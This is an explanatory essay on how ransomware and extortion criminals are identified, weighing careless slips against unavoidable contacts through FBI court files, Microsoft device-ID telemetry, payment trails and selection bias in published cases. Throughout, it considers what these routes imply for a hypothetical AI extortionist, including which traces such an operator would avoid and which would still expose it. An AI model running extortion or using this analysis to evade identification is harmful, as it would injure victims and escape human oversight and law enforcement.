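# Why ransomware criminals get identified: careless mistakes or unavoidable contact, and what each implies for an AI extortionist

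## What are the two explanations, and how can they be told apart?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files or computers so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Most gangs now steal the data first and threaten to publish it, and some skip the locking altogether. The criminals work remotely under invented names and take payment in cryptocurrency, but police and journalists still identify some of them. The usual explanation is that these people were careless. A rival explanation is that extortion requires dealing with outsiders, which leaves records however careful the criminal is. Which explanation is right matters more once the extortionist might be an AI system, which would not need to boast or reuse an old nickname but would still have to get paid.

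### How a ransomware operation runs

An attack starts with access to the victim's network. Some attackers buy it from initial access brokers, who sell stolen passwords and ready-made entry. According to *Ransomware*, a survey article in *Communications of the ACM*, someone auctioned access to Bangkok Airways' remote-login service a month before the LockBit gang stole the airline's passenger data. Other attackers send deceptive emails or exploit software that the victim has not updated. Once inside, attackers install a small program that receives commands from a server they control, give themselves administrator rights and spread from machine to machine, often with legitimate tools that attract little notice. They copy out the valuable data, delete the backups and encrypt the rest so that only a secret key they hold can decrypt it.

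The ransom note directs the victim to a private chat page, usually on Tor, a network that hides the internet addresses of sites and visitors from each other. The two sides then negotiate, which can take a long time when the victim is a large company. The gang keeps up the pressure by posting samples of the stolen files on a leak site. A victim who gives in pays in cryptocurrency, which the gang launders through exchanges and through mixers, which pool many customers' coins to blur where each came from.

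Few gangs do all of this themselves. A core group writes the software and runs the servers, the chat and the leak site, while criminals known as affiliates attack the victims for a share of the ransom. *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026) reviewed 551 sources on three of the largest gangs, Conti, LockBit and BlackCat, and found three ways of dividing the money. BlackCat's core group paid its affiliates up to 90% of each ransom. LockBit let the affiliate collect the ransom and pass 20% back. Conti paid a set wage. These arrangements determine whose wallet the victim's money reaches first and who is in a position to cheat. In early 2024, BlackCat's core group kept a $22 million ransom paid by the American company Change Healthcare, and the unpaid affiliate complained.

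Hiring brings in still more people. BlackCat interviewed applicants, LockBit asked for a Bitcoin deposit and proof of earlier activity, and Conti advertised on ordinary job sites. Affiliates shield the core group, since they access the victim's network themselves. But a gang that vets its recruits also gathers information about them, and members can turn against it. In February 2022, two days after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published chat logs covering several years of its business.

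### The slip explanation and the contact explanation

Operational security, or opsec, is the set of practices an operator uses to keep activity from being linked to a person, machine or account. The slip explanation holds that operators are exposed by opsec lapses they could have avoided with almost no effort. The strongest version of this explanation accepts that concealment tools work. Tor hides an address, and so does a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic so that websites receive the VPN's address instead of the user's. But the operator has to use these tools every time, and investigators need only one lapse to identify him.

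Several accounts attribute the identification of cybercriminals to their own mistakes. In ITPro's *The keys to catching a cyber crook*, Elise Constante of the security firm Vedere Labs says, "The human is the weak link, always." Connor Jones writes in The Register that Hector Monsegur, the leader of the hacking crew LulzSec, "only messed up once". KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site, said it was able to identify "Rey", a teenager in Jordan and a member of the extortion group ShinyHunters, because of "critical operational security mistakes". After police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, its leader also blamed carelessness, saying he "got lazy". Phipps and Nurse count that remark among his attempts to play down the damage, and it should be treated with caution because a leader who was merely lazy can promise his affiliates to do better.

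The contact explanation holds that even an operator who makes no mistakes will leave enough data with others to be identified. An extortionist must be reachable by the victim, run machines somewhere, and receive and eventually use money, and each counterpart keeps data for its own purposes. Simon Edwards, founder of the testing company SE Labs, described the problem to ITPro from the criminal's side: "I've now got to deal with you as a customer." He added that this raises the criminal's risk because the victim may track him. *Ransomware* notes that police can sometimes identify criminals from cryptocurrency transactions and have seized laundering services, including ChipMixer, which had processed $3 billion. Researchers also study exposures that require no mistake. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (2026) considers an adversary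 who matches hidden Tor sites to internet addresses using records of traffic flows.

None of these people goes as far as the strong version. Edwards speaks of higher risk, and the survey uses the word "sometimes". People who blame careless mistakes have doubts too. In Malwarebytes' *Looking over your shoulder* (2022), the writer calls getting caught inevitable and, a line later, "occasionally inevitable".

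The two camps also often describe the same event. Constante's example of the weak human is a criminal who is caught when he takes out $50,000 or more. That is a cash-out, the conversion of ransom cryptocurrency into ordinary money, goods or services. It can be called greed, but an unconverted ransom is of limited use to someone who needs money to live on. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same case, as when a criminal has to use an exchange and makes a mistake while using it.

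### From contact to reach

A mistake or a contact exposes someone only if an outside party ends up with a record, meaning the data that a contact leaves behind whether or not anyone looks at it. Somebody then has to read the record and link it to other records, and eventually to a person, machine or account. Exposure is the point at which investigators can say who or what is behind the operation. After that, they need reach, which is the power to arrest, seize, freeze or shut down.

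Identification can fail at any step. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, told ITPro that some criminals who make "a few thousand or even a few million" will never be caught, because police cannot justify the resources. In those cases the records may well exist, but nobody reads them.

Arresting one person in an encrypted conversation can let police read what the others wrote. In September 2026 Dutch police arrested Pepijn van der Stap, a convicted hacker whom they suspect of a role in ShinyHunters, while he was using his account on the encrypted messenger Signal. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say this let the police read his recent conversations with ransom negotiators in Canada and the United States. The FBI has since arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive, whom prosecutors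 have charged with extortion offences. If the sources are right, the arrest turned van der Stap's conversations into evidence against the negotiators, even though they had made no new mistake.

It is also common for criminals to be identified well before they are arrested, or without being arrested at all. German police have named Daniil Shchukin as the head of the REvil and GandCrab gangs, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the warrant mostly limits where he can travel, as Jacobs points out in *German police identify REvil and GandCrab mastermind now living in Russia*. Rey's name was public in November 2025, but Reuters did not report his detention in Jordan until October 2026. Investigators had known the identity of Peter Stokes, an alleged member of the Scattered Spider group, for about two years before his arrest, according to TechSpot's *One of Windows' most hated features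 just helped catch a 19-year-old hacker*. An arrest is therefore a poor guide to when or how someone was identified.

### The removal test

We can tell the two explanations apart in a given case by imagining that the criminal had skipped one act, then asking whether he would still have been identified and whether the extortion would still have worked. If he would not have been identified and the extortion would still have worked, the act was avoidable. If he would not have been identified but the extortion would have failed, the act that exposed him was necessary. If he would have been identified anyway, the act did not cause his exposure, however foolish it looks.

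The test has to remove a whole kind of act, not just one instance of it. Removing one hosting company shows little if the gang would have rented from another that kept the same records. Applied this way, the test sorts acts into four classes.

| Class | What it is | Everyday example | What removing it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A lapse avoidable at almost no cost | Logging in to a personal account from a work machine | Almost nothing |
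| Trade-off | A known precaution left out for a reason | Keeping a trade name that customers trust | Money, time, customers or trust |
| Necessary contact | A dealing the extortion cannot do without | Telling the victim where to pay | The extortion itself |
| Personal contact | A dealing the criminal's own life requires | Boarding a plane | Part of a normal life |

Most of the disagreement will be about trade-offs. Holland, an analyst at the security firm Digital Shadows, told Pindrop that criminals keep their opsec only "as good as it needs to be" for them to escape notice. If that is right, many apparent blunders were deliberate choices by criminals who knew about a precaution and decided it wasn't worth taking. Calling these choices careless would be wrong because business pressure led to them, but they weren't unavoidable either, since the criminals could have taken the precaution and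 still carried out the extortion at a lower profit.

The best-known slip shows how the test works. Guccifer 2.0 was the online persona through which Russian military intelligence, the GRU, passed on documents stolen from the US Democratic Party in 2016. Its operators were state hackers who wanted no ransom, but they had to hide their identities just as ransomware criminals do. The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost* recounts that researchers traced the persona to an address in France belonging to a Russian VPN service and got no further. Then, at least once, an operator logged in without the VPN. SecurityWeek places the address this revealed at GRU headquarters and calls the error an easy one to make "if the VPN is managed manually". The login was a slip because the persona would have worked just as well without it, and the trail would still have ended at the VPN.

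The famous login may not have caused the exposure, though. Ntrepid's *The DNC Hacker Indictment* describes another trail. The hackers used servers inside the United States, so the FBI could get search warrants, and it found connections to those servers coming straight from the GRU. The hackers needed a server, but it didn't have to be American, and connecting to it directly was another mistake. Even without the login, investigators would probably still have traced them to the same building. ThreatSTOP's *the high price of not stfu guccifer 2.0 reportedly identified* adds that the operators had to communicate openly and often on Twitter, which gave them many chances to make mistakes. They needed that contact to do what they wanted, and the login slip happened during it.

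A recent extortion case mixes careless mistakes and necessary contact even more thoroughly. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men whom they link to TeamPCP, a group that hid malicious code in popular software and extorted the companies it reached. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) connects several forum names to the group's alleged leader because they all advertised the same chat address to customers. Another member posted videos, supposedly of a pet cat, that placed the poster in Western Australia. Posting the videos was a mistake, since no sale depended on them. A business that sells to strangers needs some chat address, but using the same one under several names looks like a trade-off between convenience and keeping those identities separate. KrebsOnSecurity suggests that these clues probably led to the arrests, but the police have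 not confirmed this.

### What each explanation predicts

A small model shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose an operator has *n* dealings with outsiders. Let *p* be the chance that a dealing includes a slip that exposes him, and *q* the chance that a dealing without such a slip exposes him anyway. If the dealings are independent of each other, his total chance of exposure is

1 − [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]ⁿ

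On the slip explanation *q* is close to zero. On the contact explanation it is large enough to matter.

Long careers turn out to be useless for deciding between them. Set *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at zero, and a thousand dealings give a 63% chance of exposure. Swap the two values and the answer is still 63%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why "everyone slips in the end" and "everyone touches something in the end" sound equally convincing. They also take the edge off a warning that Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's Cyber Division, gave the remaining members of ShinyHunters in a video that RedState's *ShinyHunters' Forecast Turns Dark After Alleged Hacking Mastermind Nabbed in Europe* (2026) transcribed: "The longer you stay in this, the more we learn about you." Either explanation would lead one to expect that. Leatherman had just named two sources of knowledge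 that need no fresh lapse by the person exposed, arrested associates who talk and seized infrastructure, although he was trying to frighten people into surrendering and had every reason to sound well informed. (The independence assumption is also too kind to the criminal. Records pile up, and one good identification can make sense of years of old ones.)

Careful operators are a better test. As *p* falls, the slip explanation implies that exposure should fall towards zero, whereas the contact explanation implies that it should level off above zero. ITPro's *Working with the enemy* reports on three security professionals who attacked companies with BlackCat's software in 2023. One of them had managed incident response. They took about $1.2 million in Bitcoin from one victim and laundered their shares, but were still caught. This supports the contact explanation only slightly, because knowing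 how investigators work is different from acting on that knowledge every day. An exposure in which no slip can be found would settle the matter.

If criminals are identified because of careless mistakes, they should become steadily harder to identify as they learn from arrests. If unavoidable contact exposes them, they would stop making the silly errors, but investigators would still find them through payments and servers. Daniel Smith of the security company Radware told ITPro that nobody claimed responsibility for four record-breaking attacks in 2021 that flooded websites with traffic, a change from the bragging of the previous decade. A vandal can easily stay silent, but an extortionist who stops boasting must still tell the victim whom to pay.

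Van der Stap's case cannot yet count for either explanation, though it ought to be an ideal test, because the FBI did not describe the "critical information" for which it thanked industry partners. KrebsOnSecurity's *Dutch Police Arrest ‘Reformed’ Hacker in Shiny Hunters Investigation* (2026) reports that a Dutch court convicted him of data theft and extortion in 2023, that he left prison in December 2025, and that police arrested him again nine months later. He has not been convicted of anything new.

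The two explanations differ most in what they predict for an operator with no private life. Holland considers the failure to keep real life separate from crime one of the most common mistakes, and such an operator cannot make it. It also has no personal contacts and does not cash out to pay for holidays or rent, though it still does so to pay for servers or affiliates. If the slip explanation is right, the operator should stay hidden as long as it makes no technical errors. The contact explanation also predicts fewer exposures than for a human criminal, because fewer dealings leave records, but exposure remains possible because the ransom still has to arrive somewhere and the machines still have to run on someone's premises.

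## How were accused extortionists identified, according to court files?

To have a suspect arrested, American prosecutors often file a criminal complaint, in which an FBI agent swears to enough facts to show a judge probable cause. Some agents explain almost minute by minute how the evidence led from the crime to the suspect, while others give little more than the conclusion. The contents are allegations until the defendant pleads guilty or is convicted, and the agent does not have to list every lead.

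One of the detailed complaints is against Peter Stokes, a 19-year-old citizen of the United States and Estonia. Prosecutors in Chicago unsealed it on 30 June 2026, after Finland extradited him. They charge him with conspiracy, computer intrusion and fraud, and allege that he belonged to Scattered Spider, a loose English-speaking network whose members talk their way into company accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* attributes more than 100 intrusions and about $100 million in ransoms to the group as a whole. Stokes is presumed innocent, and no court has yet tested the evidence against him.

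### The attack and the ngrok account

*The FBI wrote down the Scattered Spider playbook* (Cardiet, 2026) uses the affidavit to reconstruct an attack on a luxury jewellery retailer. Around 12 May 2025, callers using two Google Voice numbers posed as employees and asked the retailer's help desk to reset passwords and register a new phone for the second login step. Within two or three hours they controlled three accounts, two of which belonged to IT administrators. Over three days they copied at least 77 gigabytes of data. They also tried to install ransomware, but the retailer's security team blocked it and eventually removed them from the network. On 15 May the attackers sent a ransom note from a mailbox they had compromised, and they later demanded $8 million. The retailer refused to pay and lost about $2 million to disruption and repairs.

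Nobody paid, so investigators had no ransom to trace and worked from the attackers' tools instead. The attackers had kept their access with ngrok, a service that lets someone outside a private network reach a machine inside it. They moved the data with Teleport, another remote-access tool, and Amazon's cloud storage. Software developers use these services every day, and the companies that run them keep records, as Google does for Google Voice.

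The FBI subpoenaed ngrok and learned that someone had opened the account at 19:21 UTC on 12 May through a VPN server at the hosting company Tzulo. This did not identify the person, according to Windows Latest's *You can't fully disable Microsoft's GDID Windows 11 tracker* (2026). So far the case fits the slip explanation's claim that concealment tools work. The attackers had dealt with an outside company that kept a record, but the record traced the connection only as far as the VPN.

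### What a GDID is

Microsoft recorded a Windows device opening ngrok's sign-up page at 19:21, the same minute. It identified the device by a number called a Global Device Identifier, or GDID. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Can Track Users Via a Windows Device ID*, which reposts a PCMag report, a Microsoft representative told investigators that the number is "designed to uniquely identify an installation of a Windows operating system", whether on a physical device or on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). The GDID is a persistent identifier, which means it stays the same across sessions and networks.

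Independent researchers who reverse-engineered Windows after the case found that the GDID comes from Microsoft, not from the hardware. According to Windows Latest, a Microsoft server assigns the number to a Windows installation when the owner signs in with a Microsoft account. Windows then stores the number, and background services attach it to the data they send back. IBTimes UK's *Windows Has a Hidden Device ID That Tracks You Beyond Any VPN* reports that a computer set up without a Microsoft account still generates a GDID, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Microsoft has published almost nothing that would resolve the conflict.

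A GDID therefore identifies a single installation of Windows rather than a person or a computer. It survives updates, but a fresh installation gets a new number, and Microsoft told the FBI that one user could have several. Windows Latest argues that Microsoft could usually connect the old number to the new one through the owner's account, but the article cites no case in which Microsoft has done so.

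The VPN made no difference, because the GDID is tied to the Windows installation and stayed the same whichever server the traffic left from. IBTimes UK makes this point to correct the idea that Microsoft saw through the VPN. Microsoft could recognise the installation without knowing the real address behind the Tzulo server.

It is less clear how Microsoft knew which page of another company's website the device had opened. A defence lawyer would presumably ask, because the weight of a record depends partly on how it was made. The matching minute could also be a coincidence, since ngrok is popular and other people may have signed up at the same moment. But coincidence is much less plausible given that the same installation visited the retailer's own website three hours later through the same Tzulo address. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft had also logged the device connecting to Microsoft's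 services through that VPN server.

At this stage the FBI had good evidence about a device, but nothing in these records identified its user or the person who had phoned the help desk.

### From a device to a name

Microsoft's records also gave investigators a history of the internet addresses from which the installation had connected. The FBI compared them with logins to accounts that it already attributed to Stokes. Windows Latest lists the matches:

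| Date | Place | The device | Stokes's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Tallinn | Connected from a local address | Snapchat login from the same address four minutes earlier; Facebook login about 80 minutes later |
| 17–18 November 2024 | New York | Connected from a local address | Matching Apple and Snapchat logins |
| 26 November 2024 | New York trip | Opened the Empire Hotel's website | Snapchat photograph of a hotel suite, posted the day before |
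| 8 January 2025 | Estonia | Logged in to the online game Growtopia | Apple and Ubisoft logins from the same address, two minutes apart, the day before |
| 2 February 2025 | Thailand | Connected from a local address | Matching Apple and Snapchat logins; photograph captioned with the name of a Bangkok hotel, posted the day before |

All of these entries were made more than three months before the attack, so nothing Stokes did on 12 May could have removed them. If he was the user, the machine's earlier history gave him away, and the VPN he allegedly used that day came too late to prevent that.

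Most of the matches show that the device and the accounts used the same internet connection, but not that the same person used both. A flatmate or another hotel guest could produce one such match. If, for illustration, fifty people had used the Tallinn address and three hundred had used each of the other two, any single match would leave many candidates, but very few people would have been in all three places on the right days. A companion who travelled with Stokes would still fit, so the Growtopia entry matters. It shows that someone used the device itself to log in to the game through a Ubisoft account, which had appeared on the same connection as Stokes's Apple account the day before.

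Investigators compared the carpet and wallpaper in the New York photograph with the Empire Hotel's advertising and concluded that the photograph showed one of the hotel's suites. A photograph is better evidence than a login that the account's owner was there, because a login shows only where the account was used.

This all depends on the accounts having been his. CyberInsider reports that investigators had already attributed them to Stokes before making the comparison. His online activity was linked to his legal identity partly by a message he allegedly sent on his birthday about a database he had just taken. The date matched his date of birth in State Department records. According to Cardiet, he also posted pictures of himself with stacks of cash and a diamond chain reading "HACK THE PLANET". Hackread's *US-Estonian Suspect Arrested Over Alleged Scattered Spider Cyberattacks* describes a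 meme that labelled characters from *The Sopranos* with the aliases of alleged members, including "Peter".

### Removing one act at a time

The removal test is easiest to apply to the hotel pictures he posted to show off. Without them, the extortion attempt would still have gone ahead, and the FBI would still have had the logins from New York and Thailand. CyberInsider also mentions travel records. Posting the pictures was therefore an avoidable mistake, but it probably wasn't what identified him.

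The importance of the birthday message is harder to judge, because the published accounts of the complaint don't establish which link came first. If investigators first connected Stokes to his online persona through the message, the identification depended heavily on one careless sentence, and a reader could reasonably give it more weight. But investigators probably had other ways to identify him, since people tend to give companies such as Apple and Facebook a real name, a phone number or a payment card.

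The ngrok account, by contrast, was a necessary contact. The attackers could have chosen a competitor, but they needed some outside machine or service to get back into the retailer's network and copy 77 gigabytes out of it. By itself, the account would have led the FBI only to a VPN server.

If the attacker had used a computer with no connection to his private life, Microsoft would still have recorded a Windows installation on the sign-up page and the retailer's website, but that installation would have had no history in Tallinn, New York or Bangkok. On this evidence, the FBI would have had no name to attach to it. Of everything in the file, the use of one computer for both the attack and private life did the most to connect Stokes to the attack.

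Using one computer for both criminal and personal activity seems more like a slip than a trade-off, though readers could reasonably disagree. A second computer is cheap beside an $8 million ransom, but keeping the two activities separate every day for years is much harder than buying a laptop. Someone who had never heard of a GDID may also have thought that the VPN was enough. The reported matches span eight months, so calling this a single lapse would be misleading.

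If he had still used the shared machine but not Snapchat, Apple or Facebook, the FBI might have reached his home anyway, though more slowly. CyberInsider describes some of the Tallinn IP addresses as residential, and an internet provider can normally identify the household that pays for a connection. Using the internet at home is therefore also a form of personal contact.

An AI extortionist with no home and no friends to message would leave a shorter trail, ending at an installation. Someone would still own or rent the computer the AI ran on, and the number Microsoft assigns to the installation would still distinguish it from every other.

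The FBI already knew about Stokes before the jewellery attack. Microsoft had sent it a criminal referral about him in October 2024, seven months earlier, citing "online services telemetry", meaning data that software reports to its maker. Investigators also had infrastructure they tied to the group. On a server linked to Stokes, they found a chat window labelled with the name of DragonForce, a ransomware brand that affiliates can rent, in which an affiliate complained about a $500 charge for a new login. The Record's *Teen suspect in Scattered Spider hacks is extradited to US* reports that the complaint also accuses him of breaking into an online communication platform in March 2023, more than two years before the ngrok account existed.

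This explains why descriptions of the GDID's importance vary so much. iTnews' *Microsoft device telemetry key to unmasking alleged Scattered Spider hacker* says the affidavit ties Stokes to the ransom demand "largely" through the identifier, whereas CyberInsider calls Microsoft's data one part of much broader evidence. Both can be right, because without the GDID prosecutors would have had a much weaker case on the jewellery attack but would still have had a suspect.

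Cardiet's article contains both explanations, careless mistakes and unavoidable contact. She calls the boastful posts operational-security mistakes of the kind that give defenders leads. A few lines later, she writes that the FBI built its correlation "across his whole digital life, not from any single connection". The second description fits the device evidence better, but it doesn't fully support the contact explanation, because most of that digital life had nothing to do with extortion.

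### Three other published routes

Personal purchases also allegedly linked Thalha Jubair, a London teenager, to extortion. Fortune (2025) reports that a New Jersey complaint accuses him of belonging to Scattered Spider under names including "Austin", "Brad" and "EarthtoStar". Prosecutors say the scheme reached at least 120 computer networks, including that of the US federal courts, and extorted 47 American organisations, which paid $115 million in total. According to the complaint, investigators found a cryptocurrency wallet on a server that Jubair controlled. Someone had used money from it to buy food delivery gift cards, and the food went to Jubair's apartment complex.

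Running a server and holding the proceeds somewhere are necessary contacts. Having dinner delivered is a personal contact and a borderline case. It looks like a slip because he could easily have paid for the meal with other money. But the test removes whole kinds of acts, and the kind here is spending the ransom on himself. A criminal who never does that has given up most of the reason for taking it. Whether the purchase counts as a slip depends on how broadly one defines the kind of act, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

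Tyler Buchanan's case is closer to a purely careless mistake. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider* describes him as a senior member of the group who has pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. In 2022 the group sent employees text messages with links to imitation login pages. A bot immediately forwarded each stolen password and one-time code so the attackers could log in to the real site before the code expired (Krebs on Security, 2025). The campaign led to intrusions at more than 130 organisations.

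The attackers needed web addresses for their imitation login pages and had to register them with a company that sells them. According to the affidavit that the FBI (2024) filed against Buchanan, the company's records showed a login to the account behind the phishing sites from an internet address in Britain, and Scottish police told the FBI that Buchanan had leased that address at the time. The group couldn't have run the campaign without registering sites, but Buchanan could have managed the account from a connection other than his own. The case closely resembles that of Guccifer 2.0, whose login was traced to a military headquarters rather than a home. Buchanan's case concerned theft and fraud more than ransom, although the group used the same methods of entry for both.

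Investigators identified Kai West through a sale. Prosecutors in New York allege that he is "IntelBroker", who stole data from companies and sold it online. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Kai West*, also gives the alias "Kyle Northern". An investigator posing as a customer bought from IntelBroker, and the payment details led to an account for which West had passed a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies a customer's identity.

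Anyone who sells stolen data must deal with buyers, and he can't be certain that none of them works for the police. The sale was a trap, but it still involved contact that the seller couldn't avoid. It is less clear whether he also needed a payment account verified in his own name. That depends on how hard it is to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money without one. Using the account could have been a careless mistake or a trade-off he made for the convenience of a regulated service.

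In all four cases, the first link came from something the crime needed, whether a tunnel, a server, a web address or a customer. This is weaker evidence for the contact explanation than it seems, because investigators begin with the victim or the stolen goods, so the first thing they find will nearly always be part of the crime. The second link is more informative because it supplied the name, and in each case it came from the suspect's personal life, through his phone apps, his dinner, his home connection or his identity documents. Two of these second links look mostly avoidable for an operator who sacrifices convenience, but the other two are harder to avoid while living somewhere and spending money.

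### Cases without a published route

In some of the best-known cases, the authorities have named a suspect without explaining how they identified him. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running LockBit under the name LockBitSupp. The indictment describes what he allegedly did but doesn't explain how investigators connected him to the alias. A plausible guess is that they found the link on LockBit's servers, which police had taken over three months before the charges. The person using the LockBitSupp account has denied being Khoroshev.

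German police have likewise given no public step-by-step account of how they identified Daniil Shchukin as the head of GandCrab and REvil. Records from years of dealing with servers, payments and employees could have exposed him, or he could have made a mistake. Because the deciding link is secret, the case supports neither explanation.

The published accounts of how "Rey" of ShinyHunters and the TeamPCP suspects were identified come from KrebsOnSecurity. They show how one outsider traced the suspects, but the Jordanian and Australian police may have started from different evidence. Reporters can't subpoena records, so their accounts tend to rely on reused names and careless posts.

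In the table, "disputed" marks a classification that reasonable readers would disagree about, and "not disclosed" marks a link that the authorities have not publicly explained.

| Case | First link | Confirming link | Class of each act | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Stokes, alleged member of Scattered Spider | Device number recorded at the ngrok sign-up | Addresses shared with his personal logins; hotel photographs | Tunnel: necessary contact. Shared machine: slip or trade-off (disputed). Logins: personal contact. Photographs: slip | Arrested at Helsinki airport and extradited |
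| Thalha Jubair, accused in New Jersey | Server holding a cryptocurrency wallet | Gift cards used for food sent to his building | Server: necessary contact. Food: personal contact or slip (disputed) | Arrested in Britain; guilty plea in a separate London case |
| Tyler Buchanan, Scattered Spider | Account that registered phishing sites | Login from a connection he leased | Registration: necessary contact. Home login: slip | Arrested in Spain; guilty plea in the United States |
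| Kai West, alleged to be IntelBroker | Undercover purchase | Payment account verified in his name | Sale: necessary contact. Account: slip or trade-off (disputed) | Arrested in France |
| Dmitry Khoroshev, alleged leader of LockBit | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cannot be classified | Charged and sanctioned; free in Russia |
| Daniil Shchukin, alleged leader of GandCrab and REvil | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Cannot be classified | Wanted by Germany; free in Russia |
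| "Rey", ShinyHunters | Official link not disclosed; a journalist followed his mistakes | Not disclosed | Slips, on the journalist's account | Detained in Jordan |
| Two TeamPCP suspects | Official link not disclosed; a journalist followed a shared chat address | Videos pointing to Western Australia, unconfirmed by police | Chat address: trade-off (disputed). Videos: slip | Arrested in Australia |

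Eight cases are far too few for percentages, and they are not a random sample. Prosecutors also choose which links to describe, which may make suspects look more careless than they were. Still, in every case in the table with a disclosed official route, investigators combined at least two records from different sources, and no single foolish act accounts for the whole identification.

### Being named and being arrested

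Stokes was arrested about 18 months after the FBI received his name. Microsoft's referral reached the FBI in October 2024, and the attack on the retailer came in May 2025, so he was allegedly still active seven months later. Hoodline (2026) dates the federal case to December 2025. Finnish police arrested him on 10 April 2026 as he tried to board a flight to Japan with two large hard drives in his luggage. They were acting on an Interpol Red Notice, which asks police forces around the world to find someone and hold him for extradition.

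Without the flight, Stokes would have stayed out of custody that day, but the FBI would still have known who he was. Travel let the police arrest him, but it helped identify him only through his earlier trips to New York and Thailand. It is easy to confuse the two roles because an airport arrest makes a better story than login records. An American prosecutor credited the charges to "years of work", and Stokes could still board aeroplanes during that time.

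Buchanan's case moved faster. The FBI filed its affidavit in May 2024, and Spanish police arrested him the following month as he was about to fly to Italy. Jubair could be arrested without travelling, because police in the country where he lived were also investigating him. He and Owen Flowers pleaded guilty in June 2026 over the August 2024 attack on Transport for London, on the first day of what the court had expected to be a six-week trial. The American charges against Jubair are separate and remain unproven.

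Khoroshev and Shchukin are in a different position only because they live in Russia, where the strength of the evidence against them hardly affects whether they go to prison. Counting arrests would make a leader in Russia look more careful than a teenager in London, even if investigators had identified both with equal certainty. It would also overstate the importance of private habits such as flying, which expose people to arrest long after investigators have used records to identify them.

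Being named has consequences even for someone the police can't reach. Khoroshev remains free as long as he stays in Russia, but the United States imposed financial sanctions on him when it charged him, which made it legally risky for American victims to pay a ransom that might go to him. Affiliates who bring LockBit a victim now have to worry that the victim's lawyers will forbid the payment. The United States also offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

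## Do court files exaggerate carelessness?

Court files probably do exaggerate carelessness, though nobody can say by how much. A court file exists only because investigators identified someone, and whoever wrote it already knew which clue had worked. Police may also have reasons to hide how the case began. To find out how careful criminals usually are, we need evidence about people who had not been caught. The best such evidence comes from a drug market that Dutch police secretly took over in 2017.

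### Careless people are easier to catch

As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 of 1,000 ransomware operators are careless and the rest are careful, and investigators catch 10% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. They would catch 30 careless operators and seven careful ones, so 81% of the operators in the court files would be careless, compared with 30% of all operators. Someone who read every file would wrongly conclude that the typical operator is careless.

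In this example, carelessness makes an operator ten times as likely to be caught, but we couldn't tell that from the court files alone. Suppose instead that 810 operators are careless, 190 are careful, and investigators catch 3.7% of each group. They would still catch 30 careless operators and seven careful ones, even though carelessness made no difference. To tell these two situations apart, we would have to know how many of the operators still at large are careless.

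The seven careful operators are also easy to overlook, because their cases make duller reading than the other thirty. Yet they matter most to the contact explanation, since something other than a mistake exposed them.

Cases are selected long before anyone is arrested. Collier and Hutchings write in *Cybercrime* that there is no central way to report these crimes, so police, online platforms and banks each see only a fraction of them. When the crime survey for England and Wales began asking about fraud and computer misuse in 2016, the measured crime rate doubled. Police then choose which of the crimes they know about to pursue. Delta reports, in an article on the work of Delft University of Technology researcher Rolf van Wegberg, that detectives depend on "often unprofessional errors" to identify suspects, and on the criminal organisation being based in the Netherlands. If detectives take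 up cases in which they already have an error to follow, careless suspects will be overrepresented before anyone is charged.

### Whatever worked becomes the mistake

After an arrest, people can easily call whatever led police to the suspect his mistake. Every identification depends on some record, and the suspect usually did something to create it, so in hindsight there is nearly always something he could have avoided doing. If investigators had linked Thalha Jubair to the alleged extortion through a hosting bill instead of food deliveries, commentators would probably have called the bill his mistake.

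An operator makes hundreds of small choices, and an affidavit mentions only the few that helped the FBI. The best way to correct for this is to check whether people who got away with it made the same choices. If nearly everyone in the business makes a particular choice, it can't explain why one person went to prison and another didn't, although it may still have led police to the one they caught.

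Before an arrest, reports tend to exaggerate the criminal's skill rather than his carelessness. *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) observes that almost every cybercrime gets reported as sophisticated, and argues that people have incentives to describe very ordinary events this way. A company that has lost its customers' data presumably prefers to blame a highly skilled attacker. Once police have a suspect, they have reason to prefer a story in which criminals always make mistakes. The same person can therefore be described as brilliant in the victim's press release and foolish in the coverage of his arrest, even though his habits haven't changed.

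### When police hide the real lead

Besides leaving things out, investigators sometimes deliberately conceal where their evidence came from by creating another explanation for how they found it, a practice lawyers call parallel construction. Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side* (2018) gives a hypothetical example. The government learns about a suspect through a secret surveillance programme and asks a local police officer to follow her car until she breaks a traffic rule. The officer pulls her over and questions her, and the authorities later pretend that the case began with the traffic stop.

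Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, examined records from 95 American criminal cases and interviewed 24 defence lawyers, officials and other experts. It concluded that agents appear to use the practice frequently, possibly every day. It also drew on a 2013 Reuters investigation, in which reporters found that a secretive unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was passing tips from wiretaps, informants and intelligence intercepts to police around the country. According to documents they obtained, agents learned in training to "recreate" the investigative trail to hide where the information had come from.

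The Justice Department declined an interview about parallel construction, saying that it "does not comment on issues surrounding investigative sources and methods". The DEA also declined, and the FBI referred questions to the Justice Department. But an unnamed senior DEA official had told Reuters that the practice was decades old and "a bedrock concept". A former federal prosecutor told Human Rights Watch that pretextual traffic stops were a little troubling but acceptable if they kept 100 kilograms of drugs off the street.

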